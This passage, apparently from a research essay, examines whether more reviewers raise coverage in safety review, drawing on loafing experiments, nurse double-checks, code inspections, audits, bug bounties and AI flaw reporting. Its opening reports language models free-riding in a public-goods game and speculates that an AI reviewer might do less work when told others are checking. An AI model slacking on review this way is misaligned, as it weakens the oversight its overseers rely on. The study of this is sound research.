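| o3-mini, high setting (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |

None of the four conventional models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini's explanations often read like an economics textbook, as when it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still free-rode when the game's settings and wording changed.

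Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not bring better cooperation and may undermine it. Their evidence that it undermines cooperation is mixed. The o3-mini model contributed more on average when it was set to reason for longer. But it also made more choices of 5 or less at the highest setting, though the budget allowed only one run at that setting and one of o1-preview, compared with five for the others. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, including how their developers trained them.

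The experiment ran between January and March 2025 with models well behind the ones developers now use. Even with current models, a game like this would not establish how an AI reviewer behaves at work. The agents in the game owned their tokens and could see the payoff from keeping them, while a model that reads code for defects normally keeps nothing by reading less carefully. The agents could also see what the others had contributed in earlier rounds, which the model in Dong's experiment on defective programs could not.

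The game does show that some models will free-ride without being told to when the rules reward it. This could matter for an AI reviewer with a fixed computing budget to divide among several tasks, especially if its instructions mention that other reviewers are checking the same model. An experiment on a real review could vary only whether the instructions mention other reviewers, but it would have to allow for two explanations if the reviewer did less when they were mentioned. The reviewer might be free-riding, or it might have reasonably inferred that its user doesn't want duplicated work.

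### From students to organisations

In laboratory experiments, the theory is most accurate about how people respond to others' contributions. They contribute less when someone else's effort makes their own less valuable, and large groups struggle when the result depends on the least careful member. The theory is least accurate when it predicts that large groups will produce little or nothing. More people contribute than self-interest alone would predict, and in a large enough group, a few such contributors are sufficient.

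How far the experimental results apply to safety review depends partly on whether organisations behave like the generous players. The students in Andreoni's crowding-out experiment earned $13.36 on average, and the largest sum at stake in Kopányi-Peuker's was 10 euros. People can easily give up a few euros on impulse, but a bank that spends $30,000 on a search has to justify it to people whose job is to ask what the bank gets in return, so its decision is likely to be closer to the self-interested calculation. Non-profit evaluators may be more like the minority of students who contributed everything, because people founded them to do this work and donors pay them to do it.

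The reassuring results for volunteers come from groups of 15 or more, but only three or four organisations might be able to run a dangerous-capability test that needs specialist staff and privileged access, however many people use the model. In groups of three, nobody volunteered a third of the time when volunteering cost half the benefit, and more than half the time when it cost 80%. Reviewers deciding separately whether to run an expensive test face a similar choice.

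Organisations have some advantages over the students. The students mostly couldn't talk to each other, didn't know who their partners were and would probably never deal with them again. METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes know one another and can agree in advance who will do what. Frontier developers are also few enough to negotiate over common precautions, unlike the anonymous groups of 14 to 16 that ended at the lowest effort. But players in most repeated games learned the group's total contribution after every round, while confidentiality often keeps reviewers from learning even that much about each other.

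None of these games requires skill. A token always reaches the group account and a volunteer always gets the job done, but a reviewer can work hard and still miss the flaw. The volunteer results are therefore most reassuring about simple jobs, such as reporting a fault that is already visible. Experiments on inspection tasks, where effort can also fail, are closer to review.

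## Do two checkers find more than one?

If a pump and its spare each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, both fail one time in a hundred. Many organisations apply the same reasoning to people when they have two nurses check a dose or two operators watch a control panel. The coverage formula for reviewers who all keep working equally hard also uses this reasoning.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may make nuclear sites less secure. He gives three reasons: common causes of failure, shirking and overconfidence.

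A common cause can disable the original and its backups together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. In a review, the equivalent is a flaw that every reviewer misses for the same reason. Backups can also fail because of shirking, which is another name for free-riding, or overconfidence, which means taking more risk because the backups seem to make it safe. Airlines once thought it so unlikely that all four engines of an aircraft would stop that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered that volcanic ash could stop all four.

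Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) repeats a calculation Sagan used to illustrate shirking. If each added person lowers individual reliability by about 15%, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable. The result depends heavily on what the 15% means. The table starts from a person who succeeds 90% of the time and shows the chance that at least one crew member succeeds.

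| Crew size | Each person's chance falls by 15 percentage points per added member | Each person's chance falls by 15% of its value per added member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 95.8% |

On the first reading, five people do worse than one, while on the second it takes eleven people to do worse than one. The experiments therefore have to measure how much less effort people make in a group, not just whether they make less.

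### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Several experiments have looked for it among people supervising an automatic system.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared individuals with pairs in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simulated flight. A computer aid alerted them when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

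On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people had missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

The experiment did not record how often each person looked at the instruments, so it is hard to say why the pairs gained nothing. The co-pilots may have loafed, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to get the pilot to act. The pilot and co-pilot also depended on the same aid, which is a common cause in Sagan's sense. Teaching people about these errors helped more than adding a second person. People who were taught about them obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after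 ordinary training.

A later study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), measured checking directly. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a report, they clicked to open two readings, and the computer logged every click. They had two other tasks to do at the same time, so each check took attention away from those. Participants who believed they shared the monitoring checked less and missed more failures than those working alone. But those working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

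In the 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues compared pairs with individuals directly. Their 36 participants each saw 144 reports in about 48 minutes. Those in pairs had met their partner, who sat behind a partition, and knew that only the team's result would count. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the averages, not observed.

| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 |
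| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125 |
| Two people checking independently at the paired rate | 119 |
| Two people checking independently at the solo rate | 137 |

Each member of a pair did about a quarter less than a person working alone. The pairs covered 125 reports, slightly more than the 119 expected at that level of effort if they overlapped only by chance. Lower effort therefore accounts for the whole gap between 125 and the 137 reports that two people working at full effort would have covered.

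Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had cancelled the benefit of the second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small experiment. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that the pairs lost about half of the possible gain to loafing. The trend over time is more worrying, because the pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of twelve blocks, but then people working alone checked more often while those in pairs checked less. The automatic system never failed during the experiment, so these are counts of checks, not of faults found.

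In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) counted the failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person did. Another group shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance. They did about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more than one person did. The feedback didn't change the task, so this is good evidence that the first group found fewer failures because they made less effort.

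Even so, a 25% drop shouldn't normally cancel the benefit of adding a second person. If a person alone finds 60% of failures, the drop leaves 45%, and two such people searching independently find 70%. The drop cancels the gain only if a person alone finds about 89%. So either the people working alone found nearly every failure, just as people working alone completed nearly every check in the 2013 study, or the partners tended to miss the same failures.

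### Checking after somebody else

When people check in turn, the second can see how good the first is. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in sequence. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the defects the first had let through than people who did the whole check alone.

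*Lean back or lean in?* then replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others received pictures on which the robot had supposedly already marked the defects, and they knew their job was to catch its errors. The robot made no errors in the first 240 pictures but missed five defects in the last 80. Students checking the robot's work found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

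In this case the second check did raise the total. The robot alone found 91 of the 96 defects, or 95%. Adding a student brought that to 98%, leaving 1.7 defects that both checkers missed. If the student had searched as well as those working alone, the pair would have found 99% and missed 0.8.

The usual records of effort would not have shown the problem. Students in both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that those working after the robot moved the mouse just as thoroughly but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Alternatively, the robot's red marks may have distracted them from unmarked defects. It may also have mattered that the students working alone had found real defects throughout, while the others had gone through 240 pictures with nothing left to find. An evaluator's logged hours could also give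 a false impression of how closely anyone looked.

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, especially for children, whose doses are easy to get wrong. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. They recorded whether anyone made a second check and whether it was independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without cues from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose she calculated.

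The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* found that nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. The primed checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse. The observed doses could have included no more than about fifty independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work.

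A primed check combines two problems that the earlier calculations treated separately. It takes less effort than an independent check, and it makes the second nurse likely to repeat the first one's mistake. If the first nurse misreads the order and announces the wrong dose, a colleague who only confirms that the syringe matches the announcement will miss the error, however carefully she looks.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, found that nurses gave the two signatures the rule required without always repeating the calculation. They were short of people and time, and they saw no point in repeating a calculation for a familiar drug and a familiar patient. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", one said. These reasons had little to do with leaving work to a colleague.

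According to a summary of the study, Westbrook and colleagues also found fewer and less serious errors when nurses made a second check that the rules did not require. Perhaps nurses take a check more seriously when they have decided that a dose needs it. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general, or have more time that day, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

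The wider medical evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, ten of them observational. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%, but it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent.

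Two people find more than one when neither can rely on the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 16 people with no security training saw pictures of nine objects for half a second and tried to spot a target. They worked alone, and the researchers combined their answers in pairs. The pairs found more of the rare targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairing people whose errors were least alike in a simple task also improved results in a separate task of spotting weapons.

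### Inspection teams in software

The best evidence on experienced professionals looking for flaws in a real product is still *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), by Porter, Siy and colleagues. Over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, they ran 88 inspections of new code for a compiler and related tools, which were meant for the developers of a telephone switching system. For each unit of about 300 lines, they chose at random whether one, two or four reviewers would inspect it, and drew the reviewers at random from a pool made up mainly of 11 developers. Some units went to two separate teams. Each reviewer read the code alone and listed suspected defects, and then the team met to decide which were real.

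Teams of two found more than single reviewers did, but teams of four, the usual size in that organisation, found no more than teams of two.

The data don't support free-riding well as an explanation. Inspections with four reviewers took significantly more working hours than inspections with two. When reading alone, reviewers in teams of four each found as many defects as reviewers in teams of two. Their individual lists went on record, a condition under which people don't loaf, according to Cymek's 2018 results.

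Overlap between reviewers' findings doesn't explain it either. In at least half of the inspections by teams of two and four, no two reviewers found the same defect while reading. Porter and colleagues tried to estimate how many defects remained by capture–recapture but gave up, partly because reviewers' lists often had no defects in common.

The remaining explanation is the meeting. Since individual reviewers found equally many defects, with hardly any overlap, four reviewers should have arrived with about twice as many as two. But larger teams dismissed a larger share of the suspected defects and discovered no more new ones in discussion. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the dismissed reports were correct. Only 13% of what reviewers reported turned out to be real defects that affected how the program worked, so a team had good reason to be sceptical, and each extra member was another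 person who could argue that a report was wrong.

The meeting can't fully explain this result, though. Two pairs, each with its own meeting, together found no more defects than a single pair, even though they almost never found the same defect. Each pair must therefore have found fewer defects than a pair working on its own. The pairs may have made less effort because another team was inspecting the same code, but the experiment did not test for that, and the samples are small enough that chance may have contributed. There were only 13 inspections by single teams of four and seven by lone reviewers, and a typical unit yielded three or four defects. Nobody knew how many defects each unit contained, so some of the differences between teams may have come from differences between units.

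### Two auditors for one set of accounts

In a joint audit of a company's accounts, two accounting firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. France has long required joint audits of many large companies, on the theory that two firms will notice more than one would and will be harder for a client to influence.

Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014) questioned the first half of that theory in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their model, a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than an audit by one firm, because each can free-ride on the other. Precision falls because the firms put in less effort, not because their work overlaps, since they combine their evidence. This is similar to the earlier case of reviewers who divide a fixed penalty, where two could find fewer flaws than one.

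Denmark provided a test when it stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found some evidence that joint audits had cost companies more, but no difference in abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than a company's circumstances would explain. Researchers use them as a rough sign that managers have manipulated the figures. By that measure, total detection did not change. But the measure is very indirect, and it cannot show how many errors the auditors corrected before publication, or whether either firm did less work because the other was there.

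### How close these tasks are to reviewing an AI model

The control-room experiments are the least like AI review, and probably too pessimistic about it. One diligent person could have checked every report, so a second person had little to add even at full effort. A single reviewer of an AI model comes nowhere near finding every flaw, which leaves more for a second to find. If a reviewer working alone finds 30% of the flaws and loafing cuts each reviewer's rate by a quarter, two independent reviewers together still find about 40%, compared with 51% at full effort. The experiments also lasted under an hour and used people with no career at stake, whereas an evaluator that publishes under its own name can expect something like individual feedback.

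The robot experiment and the hospital wards are better guides to what happens when outsiders start from the developer's own results. An evaluator that receives a long internal safety report before running any tests is like the second nurse. It will check what the report covers and may never think of what it leaves out. This is even more true of assessors who only comment on a developer's methods, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. Nurses, however, repeat the same kind of check many times a day, and evaluators testing a new model with unfamiliar behaviour would feel much less of that boredom. But a developer with a good record could make evaluators complacent, just as the robot that made no mistakes in 240 pictures did to the people checking its work.

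Lucent's inspections most closely resemble AI safety review. The reviewers were experts, the flaws were real and hard to find, and different reviewers found different ones. AI evaluators seldom meet to vote on each finding, so the losses in Lucent's meetings may not occur in AI review. But someone at the developer has to decide which reports are real, and with more reports, that person has more false alarms to check and more reason to dismiss reports quickly. If real flaws are dismissed as a result, extra reviewers could find more flaws without the developer fixing any more of them.

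Joint audits resemble AI safety review more in their institutions than in their task. The auditors are rival organisations that work for the company they examine, as many AI evaluators do, and they sign a public verdict. But accounts have to meet written standards, and auditors know roughly what a misstatement looks like. No comparable standard covers all the ways a frontier model could be dangerous, so two reviewers of an AI model are more likely than two auditors to check different things.

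Sagan's third danger, overconfidence, hardly appears in this evidence, because the researchers compared checkers, not the decisions others based on their checks. The students could not make the circuit boards worse by trusting the robot. But if a developer releases a more capable model, or releases it a month earlier, because several outside groups have examined it, it can lose more safety than the extra reviewers added, even if each reviewer worked as hard as it would have alone.

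## Does opening review to anyone raise coverage?

In the studies of nurses, code inspectors and auditors, somebody chose who would check what. Many software companies instead let anyone look for flaws and offer a bug bounty, a payment for each valid flaw that an outsider reports. Others run contests with a prize for the best result. Outsiders decide whether to join, what to examine and when to leave.

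Prizes and bounties also change why reviewers put in less effort. In the public-goods models, each reviewer benefits when somebody else finds the flaw, because the repair protects everyone. A bounty hunter who doesn't use the product gains nothing from the repair and may lose a payment if a rival reports the flaw first. Bounty hunters may still do less as others join, with the same effect on coverage as free-riding, but only because each is less likely to be paid.

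### More rivals in a contest

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses records from TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve software problems. In its regular contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automatic system scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred of them, into "rooms" of up to 20 direct competitors, all working on the same problems. The sample covers 645 problems and has 9,661 observations, each recording one room's results on one problem.

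Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors. Much of the variation came from people who signed up but didn't appear. They hadn't seen the problems or the names of their rivals, so the variation in group size was close to random, which is rare outside a laboratory. The table gives the estimated effect of one more competitor, after controlling for the skill of the competitors in the room. The average score was 283.

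| Change in points per added competitor | All problems | Problems in one field | Problems combining several fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Average scores fell as more competitors entered a room. This suggests that people tried less hard when they were less likely to win, though Boudreau and colleagues could not observe effort directly. The best score was less affected because each extra entrant might also produce an exceptional solution.

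The extra chance outweighs the lost effort only when nobody knows beforehand how best to tackle the problem. About half of TopCoder's problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. In one of these, entrants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length from the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball tactics, by contrast, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. A twentieth entrant is likely to repeat what others have done on a single-field problem, but may well try something new on one that combines several fields.

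The study's evidence that extra rivals can do harm is stronger than its evidence that they can help. Adding rivals had a significantly better effect on the best score for problems that combined fields than for other problems, but the 2.2-point gain on problems that combined fields may be due to chance. The standard error of that gain is about 1.9 points, calculated from the published standard errors by treating the two groups of problems as independent samples.

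Extra entrants have more to contribute to a review than to a contest, because a review should find as many different flaws as possible, while a contest needs only one excellent solution. Five more competitors lowered the average contest score by about 23 points, or 8%. If 15 reviewers each had an independent 5% chance of finding any given flaw, together they would find about 54% of the flaws. If five more joined and everyone's chance fell by 8%, the 20 reviewers would find about 61%. Coverage would fall only if each person's chance dropped by about a quarter or more. Contest scores don't measure the chance of finding a flaw, but a loss of effort on this scale would be too small to cancel the benefit of the newcomers.

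### Why bounty hunters move on

Bounty hunters can also take their effort elsewhere. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded finds (a scaling exponent of 1.10).

That is better than the coverage formula allows for a fixed set of flaws. But the comparison is between different programmes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a single programme doubled its number of researchers. A company with a lot of software has more flaws to find and probably attracts more researchers, and each update can introduce new flaws. The data also cover only rewarded reports, so they can't show how many people found the same flaw and received nothing.

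As a researcher makes more finds in a programme, further finds become rarer much faster than the rewards rise. The table compares a researcher's tenth find with the first, using the curves that Maillart and colleagues fitted. They measure the incentive to continue by the expected payoff, which is the total a researcher has earned by a given find multiplied by how often researchers reach that find.

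| Tenth find relative to the first | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward earned by then | 25 times | 17 times |
| How often researchers get that far | 1/71 | 1/11 |
| Expected payoff | 0.35 times | 1.5 times |

Researchers who stay with one programme therefore face a declining payoff, which they can avoid by moving between programmes. They do move, and each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. Finds also tended to cluster near a programme's launch. On the fitted curve, the tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as the first, and the last week of the first year brings about 20%.

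The study had no data on hours worked, so how much work it takes a researcher to find each flaw is unknown. Researchers may stop because the remaining flaws are too hard for them, or because they can earn money more easily elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues favour the view that each researcher has a particular set of skills and soon finds the flaws those skills can uncover.

If researchers leave for better pay, a programme could keep them by paying more for later finds. To keep the expected payoff constant, a researcher's total reward by the tenth find would have to be 71 times the first reward instead of 25 times. Programmes' total payments already grow about 2.4 times when the number of finds doubles. If researchers have run out of ideas, higher rewards won't help. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new people instead, and drawing attention to major updates, perhaps with temporarily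 higher rewards.

They also call researchers complements rather than substitutes, arguing that a newcomer with different skills finds things the others would have missed. This doesn't establish that researchers are strategic complements, who would work harder because others had joined.

Movement between programmes affects the total number of flaws found. If a developer opens a bounty on a new AI model, some of the reviewers it attracts may have stopped examining an older one. That could still be a good use of their time, since a new model is likely to have more undiscovered flaws. But reviewers could miss flaws in both models that take months of familiarity to find.

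### When a group of volunteers shrinks

In a natural experiment on Chinese Wikipedia, volunteers contributed less after their group shrank, although unpaid volunteers should be the clearest case of free-riding. Mainland China blocked access to the encyclopedia in October 2005, which suddenly removed many of its readers and contributors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors elsewhere, who could still edit, reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. If they had been free-riding on the mainland contributors, they should have contributed more after the block. In Varian's total-effort model, those who remain make up the whole loss, and in the model with limited budgets they make up part of it.

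Zhang and Zhu suggest that contributing brings social rewards, which grow with the size of the group. Several checks in their appendix support this. People who had put more work into their user pages and discussion pages cut back more than others, as did people who had revealed more about themselves. Contributors who wrote in Traditional Chinese characters, and so probably had weaker ties to the mainland, reduced their contributions by roughly 13%, compared with 44% for those who used Simplified characters.

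The 456 contributors active in the same weeks of 2004 showed no such fall, so the season doesn't seem to be the cause. People also contributed less to articles that existed before the block, so having fewer new articles to revise was not the only reason they cut back.

The block removed readers as well as fellow contributors, so it is less clear which part of the group mattered. Someone who writes in order to be read has less reason to write for a smaller audience, however many others are writing. Adding reviewers for an AI model doesn't change how many people use it, so the Wikipedia result doesn't directly predict how existing reviewers would respond. It does cast doubt on the assumption that volunteers see one another's work mainly as a reason to do less.

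Most safety review also lacks the features that Zhang and Zhu think produced the effect on Wikipedia, where contributors could see and discuss one another's work. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement may be able to share findings only with the developer. A similar effect is more likely among people who test public models and compare what they find.

### Do many eyes find every bug?

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, has long been the main example of open review. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a claim he called Linus' Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. But the software engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and have to coordinate with everyone else.

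Meneely and Williams (2009) tested the two ideas on a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by comparing its known vulnerabilities with records of who had changed each file. Meneely's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, also covers the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. Between 3% and 6% of the files in these projects had a vulnerability discovered after release. Files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have one.

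This appears to favour Brooks, but code with many contributors may be riskier to begin with. Developers have more reason to change a file that is long, complicated or central to the program, and such a file offers more opportunities for mistakes whoever works on it. The people counted were also writing code, so each of them could introduce a flaw as well as notice one.

The records also include only the security problems that somebody has reported, a limitation that *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) emphasises in its own study. Suppose two files each contain ten flaws, and each person who examines a file has a 10% chance of finding each flaw. Two people would find about two flaws in the first file, and ten people would find between six and seven in the second. The second file would have the worse record, even though more of its flaws could now be fixed. A count of known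 vulnerabilities can therefore make extra scrutiny look harmful when it is working.

*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) identified reviewers' lack of security experience and their unfamiliarity with one another as key risk factors. Reviewers' experience and familiarity with one another may therefore matter as much as their number.

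Raymond's claim is easier to refute if one takes "all" literally. *Is open source security a myth* cites an analysis of the OpenBSD operating system that found that vulnerabilities dating from the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Some flaws also appear only in rare circumstances. A failure that occurs once in a million uses takes about a million varied tests to find, and one ten times rarer takes ten times as many. But a flaw that survives for years doesn't show that extra reviewers are useless, because it might have survived longer with fewer of them.

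Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it, either. When Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, discussed why serious security flaws were still turning up in open-source code, he said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). This defence could excuse almost any failure, and Zemlin's job is to promote Linux, but it identifies a real problem with open entry. Thousands of companies can use the same free code, each assuming that somebody else has checked it, so the number of people able to review the code is a poor guide to how many have done so.

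### Opening AI models to outside testers

AI developers also invite reports from the public, through bounties and through red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Someone who finds a flaw then has to report it to everyone who can repair it. For example, the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse) may work on several companies' models.

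In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these channels existed, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Eight systems involved some coordination with other organisations, but recipients didn't pass reports on by default, so a person who found a flaw in several models had to tell each developer separately.

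Someone reporting a flaw that affects Anthropic, Google and OpenAI must give a total of 17 or 18 answers on the three companies' vulnerability forms. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, that requires six answers and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public registries. They designed it with some of the organisations that would receive the reports, including Hugging Face and the security coordination centre CERT. Longpre and colleagues have an interest in showing that the existing system works badly, but anyone can check their counts of fields and features against the forms.

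The duplication they describe is mostly one person reporting the same flaw several times. A shared form reduces this repetition, but it would reduce overlap between reviewers only if they could learn what others had already reported. However, publishing a flaw before it is fixed could help attackers.

Sharing reports could still protect many more people, even if nobody searches more. If a tester finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models and tells only one company, the other four models keep the flaw until somebody finds it again or passes on the report. But more reports could also lead developers to dismiss more valid ones. The researchers and testers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI reported flaws they had already found, so their sessions could help improve the form but not measure whether people would search more.

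Neither the number of participants nor the number of successful attacks is enough to estimate how much coverage a public competition adds. Suppose 500 people make 10,000 successful attacks on a model in 4,000 hours. Many of the attacks may be rewordings of the same trick. If they exploit 40 distinct weaknesses, and the developer already knew about 30 of them, the competition has found ten new ones, or one for every 400 hours of work. If the model had 100 weaknesses and the developer already knew about 50, coverage has risen from 50% to 60%.

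An investigator making that calculation for a real model would need a rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same weakness, and the developer's own list from before the competition. The hours would have to include those of people who found nothing. The total number of weaknesses would remain unknown, but the investigator could estimate it by capture–recapture from a record of everyone who found each one. Organisers would also have to ask what the entrants would otherwise have been testing, since some of the ten new finds may have diverted effort from testing another model.

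Even these records wouldn't show whether a larger crowd makes each person try less hard. Finding that out again requires random assignment, for example to groups of 10, 50 and 250 people who know their group's size and test the same model separately for the same prizes.

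## Does outside review of AI models add to developers' own effort or replace it?

Outside reviewers can also change how much the developer does. The developer has more staff, computing power and access than any of them, so a small cut in its testing could cancel a large contribution from outside. In Varian's total-effort model, a developer with the most at stake reduces its effort by one unit for every unit that others supply. But outsiders often need the developer's help, and their findings may lead it to test things it would otherwise have ignored.

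### What developers and outsiders publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published at a model's release against 248 later sources. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later ones, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and 20 came from developers that tested both their own models and other companies'.

The researchers checked each report for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. For environmental impact and financial cost, a report also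 scored 1 if it gave technical details that could be used to estimate them.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the two averages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that outsiders are doing work that developers have left to them.

The 0.77 average probably includes 191 results that developers published later as well as the 186 release reports, because the published quarterly scores for the release reports alone average 0.56. The later results would have to average about 2, which is plausible because Reuel and colleagues found that later reports tended to be more comprehensive.

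A developer also scored 0 for every topic its release report left out, which happened in 873 of 1,302 possible cases (186 reports on seven topics). Outsiders seem to have received scores only for the topics they studied, since there are 1,388 outside scores for sensitive content and none for labour. Release reports averaged about 1.7 on the topics they did cover, and counting only those topics makes the gap between developers and outsiders about half as large.

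The choice of sources probably also raised the outsiders' average. Papers from the literature search counted only if they were peer-reviewed, and a paper that explains its methods well enough to be published will usually earn a 3. The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test was.

### Why falling disclosure doesn't prove replacement

Developers' reports have become less informative. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic, and also found that reporting of environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

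If developers were leaving these topics to outsiders, their own reporting should have fallen most on the topics where outsiders are most active. The table compares models released in 2022 with those released in the first three quarters of 2025, using the published quarterly averages weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Topic | Outside results, all years | Developers' average score, 2022 | Developers' average score, 2025 |
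|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1,388 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias | 465 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance | 386 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial cost | 164 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 162 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Environmental cost | 154 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Labour | 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Developers' reporting on sensitive content, the topic outsiders study most, fell by about a quarter, while their reporting on environmental cost and labour fell by more than 80%. If outside review were replacing developers' own effort, reporting should have fallen more on the topics outsiders study most. This is only weak evidence against replacement, because the 2022 group had just 17 models, from a different mix of developers than the 47 in 2025. Public concern about a topic could also lead both developers and outsiders to study it, which would hide any replacement.

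Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, most of them at companies or non-profits. The interviewees gave other reasons for the decline. One, at a for-profit company, said that the company played down bias because of the political climate. The same person said that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad. Others mentioned shortages of staff and good tests.

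None of the quoted interviewees said that their organisation did less because outsiders were already covering a topic. But the interviewers had no direct question about this, only one about reliance on outside evaluators, in an optional part of the interview. They also found the interviewees through their own contacts. An employee may not know, or may not want to admit, that the company relies on other people's work.

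More fundamentally, the study measures what companies publish, not how much effort they make. A company that stops publishing its energy use because the figure is embarrassing may still measure it. If a company still tests for bias as thoroughly as before but keeps the results private, outsiders have replaced its disclosure but not its testing, and they may repeat tests it has already run.

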